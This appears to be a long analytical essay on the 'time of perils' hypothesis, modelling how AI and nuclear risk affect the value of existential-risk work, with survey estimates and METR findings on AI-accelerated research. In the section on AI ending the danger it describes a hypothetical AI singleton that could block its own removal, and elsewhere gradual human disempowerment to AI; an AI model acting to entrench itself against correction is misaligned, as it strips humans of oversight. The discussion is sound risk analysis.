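The length of the peril matters so much because the model applies the full risk in every perilous century. This assumption suits a state risk better than a transition risk. Suppose that AI poses a single 25% risk whenever it arrives, and that the nuclear risk is 1% per century until then. Even if AI took twenty centuries to arrive, humanity would have a 61% chance of reaching safety. If humanity instead faced a 20% risk in each of those centuries, its chance would be about 1%.

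### Every danger has to fall

Thorstad's model combines all dangers into a single total risk, which can become very low only if the risk from each danger does. Humanity's chance of surviving a century can't be higher than its chance of surviving the largest danger in that century. The largest danger that remains after the time of perils therefore limits how valuable the future can be.

Suppose the peril in the running example lasts only until the end of this century. If the AI risk then disappears but the nuclear risk stays at 1% per century, the later future is worth 99v. If the total risk instead falls to 0.01% per century, the later future is worth 9,999v. The last column of the table shows the value of reducing this century's AI risk by one percentage point.

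| Later AI risk per century | Later nuclear risk per century | Value of the later future | Value of one point off the AI risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49v | 0.50v |
| 0.01% | 1% | 98v | 0.98v |
| None | 1% | 99v | 0.99v |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 4,999v | 49.5v |
| None | 0.01% | 9,999v | 99v |

This century's nuclear risk lowers the value of AI safety work by only 1%, but the nuclear risk in later centuries can change that value a hundredfold. If the nuclear risk in those centuries is 1%, the value is almost the same whether the later AI risk is 0.01% or zero.

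Other dangers can limit the value of the future further. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk over the next century at about 3% from engineered pandemics and another 3% from unforeseen dangers of human origin. If those two risks recurred every century, the later future would be worth about 16v, even if AI and nuclear weapons never posed a risk again.

The ceiling can make lasting nuclear work more valuable than AI safety work. This example again assumes that the AI risk ends after this century and that the nuclear risk would otherwise stay at 1%. Cutting this century's AI risk by a tenth is worth 2.5v. Cutting the nuclear risk by a tenth in every later century is worth 8.3v, even though humanity has only a 74% chance of reaching those centuries. In the Simple Model, ending the AI risk forever was worth 825 times as much as ending the nuclear risk forever, because the AI risk recurred. Here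 only the nuclear risk continues after this century. But people alive now may have little power over nuclear policy in the thirtieth century, so the comparison matters only if they can find interventions with lasting effects.

The hypothesis can also more than offset the value a nuclear treaty loses when AI arrives early. The 1% nuclear risk in the running example covers the 74 years to 2100. If AI arrives after seven years and ends the nuclear danger, a treaty that halves the nuclear hazard raises the chance of survival by only 0.036 percentage points. If the total risk then falls to 0.01% per century, surviving is worth 10,000v, so the treaty is worth 3.6v. In the Simple Model, the treaty's gain of 0.375 percentage points was worth about 0.015v.

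The risk also has to stay low. Suppose it falls to 0.01% per century, except that every sixth century has a 20% risk. The later future is then worth 29v instead of 9,999v. Even one such century in every hundred would reduce it to about 480v.

### Rethink Priorities' scenarios

In Thorstad's model, the risk changes once and every century has the same value. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines four paths for extinction risk with five paths for the value of the world. Its model works in years instead of centuries, so it can also represent a policy that lasts for only one election cycle.

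On the first path, the annual risk stays at 0.22%, or 20% over a century. On the second, the time of perils, the risk stays at that level for a hundred years and then drops to 0.01% a year. The third path adds another dangerous period later. Muñoz Morán calls such periods "great filters", a term from the economist Robin Hanson, and treats the time of perils as the case with only one. On the fourth path, the risk declines exponentially towards a floor.

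The table shows the value of a 0.01% relative reduction in the risk for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023. Logistic growth speeds up at first and then levels off at a cap.

| Path of the risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
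| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

If the value of the world is constant, the time of perils hypothesis makes the cut in risk about 18 times as valuable as it is under constant risk, because surviving the year gives about 8,000 more years on average instead of 450. The factor rises to about 160,000 under cubic growth, because growth adds most of its value in distant centuries that a civilisation under constant risk almost never reaches.

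The table's unit is a year of the world in 2023, which Muñoz Morán equates with about 8 billion people, each living the equivalent of 0.85 years in full health. With constant value, the cut is worth about 3.4 million healthy years under constant risk and 60 million under the time of perils. A donor who could otherwise buy a healthy year for $100 should pay up to $340 million for the cut in the first case and $6 billion in the second.

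A second great filter lowers the value of the cut by only 18% to 19%, because it gives humanity one more chance of about 20% to fail. (Muñoz Morán's list of takeaways says about 25%. It also says that cubic growth makes the cut 11 million times as valuable under the time of perils, but the report's own figures give about 6 million.)

The value also depends on how long the protection lasts. Under the time of perils with constant value, extending it from 5 years to 50 makes the risk reduction ten times as valuable. Extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the value, because most of the danger is over after the first hundred years. With two great filters, protection that lasts 2,000 years is worth 22% more than under a single peril, because it also covers the second dangerous period.

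Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years. Political and technological change can undo them, and someone else might have done the same thing later. If another government would have passed the same law in year five, it is unclear how much credit the first government should get for the later protection.

These scenarios vary the shape of the risk but not how low it eventually falls. A post-peril risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% per century, the least favourable row in Thorstad's table. At that rate, humanity has about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of lasting another million years. Someone who expects much lower risk after the perils would find the value in the time of perils row far too low. If the post-peril risk were ten times lower, the cut would be nearly ten times as valuable with constant value, and nearly 10,000 times as valuable under cubic growth.

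### When the risk falls gradually

Muñoz Morán's exponential decline adds only 5% to the value of the cut when the value of the world is constant. The decline is probably too slow to help a civilisation that would last about 450 years on average at today's risk.

A faster decline would give a very different result. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% per century and falls towards zero. If it halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it falls by a tenth every century, the chance is about 12%. If it falls by only a hundredth, the chance is less than one in a billion. A gradual decline can therefore give humanity a substantial chance of long-term survival, as a sudden drop can, but only if most of the decline happens within the first several centuries.

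Muñoz Morán proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the universe lasts forever. The proof requires that the risk doesn't fall to zero. If the risk does reach zero, the expected future can be infinite in the model, although physical limits would presumably end it eventually.

The risk can also appear to decline when nothing about the world improves. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, but its level is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Civilisations with a high risk tend to die early, so one that has lasted a long time probably has a low risk. After n centuries of survival, its chance of catastrophe in the next century is 1/(n + 2), which is one half at the start and about 1% after a hundred centuries. The expected number of centuries is infinite, but only about 16 of them fall within the next billion years, so an infinite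 expected future can hold very little value on the timescales people usually consider.

A shorter horizon removes most of these difficulties. According to the EA Forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes excludes any effects of existential risk work after 3023. The post endorses this cutoff on the grounds that the effects probably fade quickly. Over ten centuries, surviving a one-century peril is worth 9.6v if the later risk is 1% per century and 10v if it is 0.01%. If every century carried a 20% risk, it would be worth 4.5v. On this horizon, the hypothesis roughly doubles the value of surviving, and how low the later risk falls hardly matters.

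### A small chance of a very safe future

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, another report for Rethink Priorities, lists what someone must believe in order to treat existential risk reduction as overwhelmingly valuable because of the time of perils. It examines the version in which AI causes most of the present danger and also brings it to an end. This version makes four main claims:

- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
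- Aligned AI will bring the risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The future will then be long, large and good.
- Morality gives overwhelming weight to bringing about such a future.

Bernard divides these claims into 18 premises. One is that aligned AI will be capable enough to deal with the dangers that don't come from AI. In the running example, the later future is worth 9,999v if this premise is true and 99v if it is false.

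Bernard gives no probability for any of the 18 premises, but considers it reasonable to think they are unlikely to all be true. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 15% chance that all of them were true. At 80% each, the chance would be 1.8%. These figures are probably too low, because the premises support one another and Bernard accepts that the argument may not need all of them.

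The hypothesis can account for most of the value of surviving this century even if it is unlikely to be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the later risk is 0.01% per century and a 90% chance that it is 1%. Surviving this century is then worth 0.1 × 10,000v + 0.9 × 100v, or 1,090v, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the less likely case. Averaging the two risks first would give a risk of about 0.9% per century and a value of only 111v.

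The same arithmetic makes the result depend heavily on the most optimistic possibility that anyone takes seriously. A 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century contributes as much as certainty that it falls to one in ten thousand. Bernard warns that anyone who justifies existential risk work by this version alone must be willing to let probabilities below 1% drive their decisions. The hypothesis would add much less under decision theories that give small probabilities less weight than expected value does.

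## Is it credible that risk will soon fall and stay low?

People who think existential risk is high today usually blame technology. Science has given humanity ways to destroy itself that didn't exist in 1900, and it will probably provide more. *High risk, low reward* points out that this reasoning suggests later centuries will be more dangerous than this one. Anyone who expects a time of perils therefore needs some reason to think that risk will fall. For valuations like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's to hold, it would have to fall by a factor of about 1,900. Writers have offered four reasons: people may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, humanity may settle other planets, and AI may manage dangers that people can't.

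### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people changed little. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why these virtues should grow or how they would reduce the risk so much, and tests two of the virtues.

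If a country with 5% of the world's people started acting for all of humanity, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad concludes that unity could make prevention at most about twenty times as important to such a country, which is far less than the hypothesis needs. Caring twenty times as much about a danger also doesn't make it twenty times smaller. Even if it did, a 20% risk per century would fall only to 1%, and the future would be worth 99 centuries instead of 10,000.

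More patient governments would give more weight to future generations. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies and commissioners for this purpose, with some effect on climate policy. But Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

These virtues might reduce risk more together than separately. If unity and patience each cut the risk twentyfold, a 20% risk per century would fall to 0.05%. Thorstad accepts that a combination might be enough, but has seen no detailed argument for it. A wise generation could also remove a danger by a single decision, such as dismantling every nuclear weapon, but later generations would still know how to build the weapons, so each would have to make the same choice.

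### Richer societies buying more safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a more definite mechanism in 2020. As a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to its welfare, while its members have more to lose by dying. The society should therefore spend a growing share of its income on safety, until the risk begins to fall. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with wealth a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one.

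Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has three doubts about it. In the 2020 model, danger comes from consumption, which is true of climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from technology. The model also assumes that moving workers and research into safety makes people safer, but safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Finally, the model assumes that society makes the best possible choices.

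Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model and believe that the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. Technology now creates the danger directly. A society can consume everything its technology allows, or give up part of that to ban risky processes and pay for services such as pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, then

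hazard rate = constant × Aᵅ × xᵝ

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology without consuming any more would halve x, so its hazard would fall by half. The hazard falls only because β is greater than α. Otherwise, people could make themselves safer only by becoming steadily poorer.

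Whether society makes the sacrifice depends on relative risk aversion, η. If η is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving its own technology forever; otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. The simulation sets η at 1.5 and today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. In that simulation, the hazard rises for another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing its own existential catastrophe. The simulated planner discounts future welfare at 2% a year, so this result doesn't require unusual patience.

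With these settings, however, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. The risk would still be about 2% per century five centuries after the peak, and would not reach 0.01% until about eighteen centuries after it. Humanity can still have a very long future, because the later risks shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. The chance of survival is sensitive to the starting level of risk. If the hazard were twice as high at every date, that chance would fall from 65% to 42% (0.65²).

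Stopping technological progress would not help in this model, because humanity would then face today's hazard forever. In the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero.

The rebuilt model answers Thorstad's first doubt, but it handles dangerous safety research only by assuming that β exceeds α, so that sacrifices can always outpace new dangers. It still assumes good policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn their conclusions. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2020 model, quotes Carl Shulman's main criticism, that the model treats safety as one collective decision by the whole world. Real countries compete, and more wealth won't reduce a danger that persists because governments don't trust each other. The United States has become far richer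 since 1945, but it keeps thousands of nuclear warheads because its rivals have them too.

### Settling other planets

Sagan believed that every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space. If humanity had several self-sufficient settlements, and any of them could repopulate the others, a catastrophe would have to strike them all to cause extinction. If five settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the probability that all five would fail in the same century would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

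The calculation fails if one danger can reach every settlement. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take control of Earth and then be unable to defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settlement helps most against natural disasters, but Ord puts the total risk from these over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all dangers. A 1% risk per century from something that could destroy all five settlements would still limit the value of the future to 99v.

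Settling other star systems might protect people even from AI, since a danger in one system would take years to reach the next. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away, which is too late. His reply is strong if the high risk recurs every century. But if AI poses a one-time risk, humanity has a better-than-even chance of lasting twenty centuries, so settlement could still come in time.

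Space settlement could protect better against nuclear war than against AI, because a war between countries on Earth might not reach a distant colony. But some writers think settling space would create new military conflicts.

### AI that ends the danger

*High risk, low reward* sets AI aside in a footnote because the argument raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many people who believe in the time of perils think that AI causes most of the danger now and will later end it.

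Part of the expected fall in risk would happen even if AI did nothing to reduce it, because the risk from superintelligence is largely limited to the period when it arrives. Matthew Rendall makes this objection to models with a constant risk, and adds that if superintelligence is impossible, the danger never existed. In the running example, the later future is worth 99v if only the nuclear risk recurs, compared with 2.9v if both risks do.

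To raise that value to 9,999v, something has to reduce the nuclear risk and every other danger as well. Writers have suggested several ways that AI might do this:

- **A single authority.** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses a "singleton", a decision-making body that has no rival able to challenge it. It could be an AI, or a world government that relies on one, and it could stop anyone from starting a war or releasing a pathogen.
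- **Better agreements.** AI could help rival countries find terms that suit them both and check that each side keeps its promises.
- **Better defences.** AI could detect new diseases, design vaccines and help people survive a nuclear winter by producing food without sunlight.

A single authority would do the most to end the danger of nuclear war, because there would be no rival states to fight one. Agreements would reduce the danger but leave countries able to rebuild their weapons. Defences could increase the danger for a time, because a country with a reliable missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the shield was ready.

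To reduce the nuclear risk from 1% to 0.01% per century and keep it there, AI would have to prevent 99 of every 100 nuclear catastrophes. Suppose an AI-run peace eliminates the nuclear risk but has a one in ten chance of breaking down each century, after which the 1% risk returns for good. If there were no other dangers, humanity would last about 110 centuries on average instead of 100, because the peace adds only the ten centuries it is expected to last. For humanity to last 10,000 centuries on average, the chance of a breakdown would have to be about 0.01% per century.

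No government has lasted nearly that long. But software can copy its goals exactly and keep backups, so an AI authority might be far more stable than any human institution. This is the best reason to think that AI could keep the risk low as well as reduce it.

Stability would also preserve an authority's mistakes. An authority powerful enough to prevent every war could also prevent anyone from removing it, and if it had bad goals, its permanent rule would be an existential catastrophe. A singleton therefore offers the most lasting safety but may add the most to the AI risk. Anyone who expects a singleton to end the time of perils should include the chance of a bad one in their estimate of the AI risk.

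### New dangers that could last

AI could also create dangers that continue after people have survived its arrival. If developers introduced a new generation of AI every ten years, and each generation carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the risk would be about 1% per century, the same as the nuclear risk in the running example. Rival governments with powerful AIs could also recreate the nuclear stand-off with faster weapons and less time to think.

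*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a slower danger, in which people gradually lose power to AI systems until they can't recover it. It also describes how AI could prevent the fall in risk that the Kuznets curve predicts. If the values of powerful AI systems become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, society may never make the sacrifices that would reduce the risk.

AI that speeds up research would make dangerous inventions arrive sooner. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the speed-up reduces total risk if the inventions pose state risks and safer technology lies ahead. If they pose transition risks, it may raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. An aligned superintelligence might handle these inventions better than people could, but its defences would have to keep up with whatever it helped people invent.

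### What faster AI research shows

Thorstad has also doubted that AI will improve itself rapidly, partly because good ideas get harder to find as a field advances and because one slow step can hold up a whole research programme. Recent findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, count against this view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

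*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in AI research to AI itself and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Diminishing returns could still appear, but the bottlenecks that Thorstad expected have not yet stopped AI from speeding up research.

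These findings bear on the time of perils hypothesis mainly through how long the peril will last. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16v when the peril lasts two centuries and 20v when AI ends it within this century. If the later risk is 1%, the same cut is worth only 2v, even with the shorter peril. The value of the cut therefore depends much more on the later risk, which METR did not study, than on when the peril ends.

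Faster progress could make AI's arrival more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has also tested models' judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Keeping the peace for thousands of years would require a great deal of judgement that nobody could quickly check.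 But these results describe the models of 2026, and an AI able to end the time of perils would be far more capable.

### Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

Thorstad concludes that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that they don't need to be conclusive, because a small chance of an enormous future can dominate the average. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will be 20% in every century, which makes the future worth 4v, and gives a 1% chance to a risk of 0.01%, which makes it worth 9,999v. The expected value is

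0.99 × 4v + 0.01 × 9,999v = 3.96v + 99.99v ≈ 104v

About 96% of this comes from the safe future, which the person considers very unlikely. The table shows how the result changes with the probability they give to that future (their credence).

| Credence in the safe future | Expected value of the future | Share that comes from the safe future |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,004v | 99.6% |
| 1% | 104v | 96% |
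| 0.1% | 14v | 71% |
| 0.01% | 5.0v | 20% |
| 0.001% | 4.1v | 2% |

The two possibilities contribute equally to expected value when the credence in the safe future is about 1 in 2,500. At any higher credence, the safe future contributes most of the expected value.

The writer known as Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument with larger numbers. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that lasting safety is possible, and a one in ten chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding a catastrophe now. Together, these odds reduce the value of avoiding the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the safe future could contain 10⁵² people, a figure Bentham's Bulldog takes from Bostrom.

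Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that 1% is a high probability for such a specific claim. The version of the hypothesis behind the largest valuations combines four claims:

- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall dramatically within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
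- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the probability of all four claims being true is near 1%, or even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. People can imagine countless detailed futures, most of which must be very unlikely because at most one of them can happen. If each claim had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, and the safe future in the table would account for only a fifth of the expected value.

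Some of those imagined futures are terrible. In Thorstad's example, a dictator named Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. If such a future were as likely as the safe one, and as bad as the safe one is good, the two would cancel out, so the argument depends on which is more probable. Chappell's original argument made an exception for this case, and Chappell replies in a comment on Thorstad's essay that such dystopias are much less credible than the time of perils.

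Thorstad also warns that the argument weakens each time someone applies it to another doubtful assumption. Multiplying 9,999v by 1% leaves about 100v, still far more than 4v, but a 1% chance that a second doubtful assumption is true reduces this to about 1v. With Bostrom's ten million centuries, the argument still works after three such discounts but fails after a fourth.

Chappell objects that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that *High risk, low reward* called the arguments inconclusive without claiming that the hypothesis has a negligible probability. Chappell is right that an inconclusive case is no reason to ignore the hypothesis. But the dispute depends on what probability we should assign to the hypothesis, which the reply doesn't establish.

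### What probability does the hypothesis deserve?

Replying to Thorstad online, Linchuan Zhang compares the hypothesis with other possible histories of risk. There are four main options:

- The evidence that risk is high today is wrong.
- Risk has always been high and always will be.
- Risk was low, is high now and will stay high.
- Risk was low, is high now and will become low again.

Anyone who accepts that risk is high must reject the first option. The second is very hard to reconcile with humanity's past. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving that long is less than 1 in 10²⁹⁰. That leaves the last two, and Zhang sees no reason to consider a permanent rise much more likely than a temporary one. People's own risk of death often rises and falls again, as it does during an infection, whereas hardly anyone repeatedly faces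 a one in four chance of dying.

In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that the last option includes many histories that wouldn't produce an enormous future. The fall in risk could come late, be too small, or reverse. Risk might also oscillate or drift at random, and if large changes are rare, today's conditions will probably persist. Zhang accepted that the original comparison had overlooked oscillation, and that these general considerations might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false. In the table, the safe future still accounts for 71% of the expected value even at 99.9% confidence.

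How far the risk must fall also affects how plausible the hypothesis is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. For the future to be worth 9,999v, humanity would have to reduce its total risk to roughly that upper limit. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives requires a much lower risk, and Zhang agrees that a fall far below the historical level is harder to believe.

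Rendall thinks it reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% probability to a development that secures humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space. When asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said the judgement was subjective but was fairly sure that 0.5% would be too low. At 5%, the future in the example is worth about 504v.

Rendall also gives an example of how uncertainty about a constant risk can resemble a falling risk. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, thinks the risk is at most 0.01% a year. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate.

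Nobody can calculate the right credence from these arguments. But anyone who assigns a probability below 1 in 2,500 to a later risk of 0.01% per century is claiming to know a great deal about the distant future, and Thorstad's objections don't justify that claim. They are stronger against versions that require the risk to stay far lower for a billion years.

Analysts with a reasonable credence in lasting safety can still exaggerate the value of acting now. Zhang notes that they may combine the large reduction in risk from possible worlds that stay dangerous with the enormous future from worlds that were never very dangerous. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the world stays dangerous, so that a programme would cut this century's risk by one percentage point and surviving would be worth 5v. There is a 1% chance that surviving is worth 10,000v, but then the risk is already so low that the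 programme can cut it by only 0.01 percentage points. The programme is worth about 0.06v. Multiplying the average cut by the average value of survival would give 1.04v, which is about 17 times too high. The time of perils hypothesis avoids this error only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

### When the average has no limit

When later risk is uncertain, the average value of surviving the peril depends mostly on the lowest risk considered. Suppose someone considers six levels equally likely: 1% per century, 0.1%, and so on down to 1 in 10 million. Surviving the peril is then worth about 1.9 million v on average, and nine-tenths of that comes from the lowest level. Adding a seventh level, 1 in 100 million, raises the average to about 16 million v, even though each of the other levels becomes slightly less likely.

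The average value grows without limit as the list extends to lower levels of risk, unless each tenfold fall in risk is less than a tenth as likely as the one before. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a strange coincidence if credence shrank fast enough to cancel the growing value. Thorstad would reply that a claim of longer unbroken safety is a stronger claim and should be less likely, but this doesn't show that the likelihood falls fast enough to stop the average from growing.

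Physical limits make the average finite, but its size depends mainly on where the limit lies. If humanity could last only as long as Earth stays habitable, perhaps another ten million centuries, survival could be worth at most about ten million v. Spreading to other stars could raise that limit enormously. With no limit, the expected value of a nuclear treaty may be infinite, but so may the expected value of doing nothing, since humanity might survive anyway. If both are infinite, comparing them gives no reason to prefer the treaty.

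Some philosophers and mathematicians would avoid these problems by ignoring very small probabilities. Thorstad mentions cut-offs of around 1 in 100,000 (Condorcet), 1 in a million (Borel) and 5 in 10¹⁶ (Monton). The treaty in the running example raises the chance of surviving this century by 0.375 percentage points. If we assign a 1% probability to lasting safety, the chance that the treaty secures a very long future is about 1 in 27,000, which is above all three cut-offs.

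A donor who pays a thousandth of the treaty's cost provides a thousandth of that chance, about 1 in 27 million, which passes only Monton's cut-off. Thorstad quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that society as a whole can affect the distant future with probabilities well above any plausible cut-off. He replies that doubts about the empirical claims, decision theory and ethics could together push some of the best cases below even Monton's. But it is hard to defend a cut-off that the treaty passes and each of the thousand donations that pay for it fails.

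## How large are these effects for AI and nuclear war?

AI risk could reduce the benefit of work to reduce nuclear risk by a negligible amount or by half, depending on whose estimate of AI risk is right. Published estimates differ partly because people disagree about the dangers and partly because they answered different questions.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

The two newest surveys are from 2026. In February, the 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk whose AGI forecasts appear above also estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports AI experts' estimates, made in May and June, of the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

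The table also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and two older sources, Ord's *The Precipice* and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) tried to change each other's minds over several months.

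| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median or single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
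| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no end date | 5% |
| 2022 | Tournament participants | AI killing more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| 2022 | Tournament participants | AI causing extinction, or leaving fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
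| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |

The February figure of 25% covers every cause, so treating it as the risk from AI alone and multiplying the remaining 75% chance of survival by the chance of surviving nuclear war would count nuclear war twice. If the total risk is 25% and the nuclear risk is 1%, the other dangers together pose a risk of 1 − 0.75/0.99, or 24.2%. Some respondents doubted that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe if human values survived.

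People who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it is high, which probably raises their estimates. A similar effect appeared at a public event at Harvard. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to small changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

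The 2026 experts' answer depends heavily on how fast AI advances. In their slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. The acceleration in AI research that METR measured makes that scenario hard to believe, but the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical tasks by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger, on the question closest to the one in the running example. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Work on preventing nuclear war therefore loses a fifth of its value on the first estimate and about a thousandth on the second.

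### Estimates of the risk from nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. The survey's question was about wars that kill at least ten million people, and most such wars would probably not be existential.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median or single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
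| 2024 | 110 experts and 41 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons killing at least ten million people before 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% |
| 2022 | Tournament participants | Nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Nuclear experts 8%, superforecasters 4% |
| 2022 | Tournament participants | Nuclear weapons causing extinction, or leaving fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | Nuclear experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% |
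| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war within 100 years | 0.1% |
| 2008 | Participants at a conference on catastrophic risk | Human extinction as a result of nuclear wars before 2100 | 1% |

A newer survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), reports that 78% of 447 strategists predicted no use of nuclear weapons within ten years, up from 52% a year earlier. The survey gives no probability of nuclear use, and the remaining 22% can't be read as one, because even if every strategist had put the chance at 40%, all of them could still have predicted no use.

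If the annual risk implied by the experts' 5% in the 2024 survey stays the same until 2100, the chance of a war that kills at least ten million people is about 17% over the 74 years. To match the running example's existential risk of 1%, about one such war in 17 would have to be existential. The superforecasters' figure implies about a 3.5% chance of such a war, so more than one in four would have to be existential.

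The tournament's figures suggest a lower proportion, even for much larger wars. Dividing the median risk of extinction by the median risk of catastrophe gives about one in 15 for the nuclear experts and one in 54 for the superforecasters. These ratios are rough and leave out permanent collapse, but they suggest that 1% is high for the direct existential risk from nuclear war.

### Has the risk of extinction from nuclear war been overestimated?

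In 2024, Vasco Grilo argued that even the superforecasters' 0.074% was far too high. Grilo multiplied three numbers:

- a 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.2% chance that the world then can't produce enough food
- a one in a million chance that the food shortage leads to extinction

The result is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. Grilo combined this with a much lower estimate based on the death tolls of past wars to get about 1 in 170 billion a year. Over 74 years that is about 1 in 2.3 billion, more than a million times lower than the superforecasters' estimate.

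The third number is the weakest. Grilo derived it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this is an average over all conditions, while the calculation needs the risk during a worldwide famine. Grilo replied that humans would be as vulnerable as a typical mammal species only when food was short. That could be true, but the typical lifespan of a mammal species doesn't establish it.

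Grilo combined the two estimates by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which also lowers the result. If both estimates are equally credible, a survival model should use the ordinary average, which is 47 times higher.

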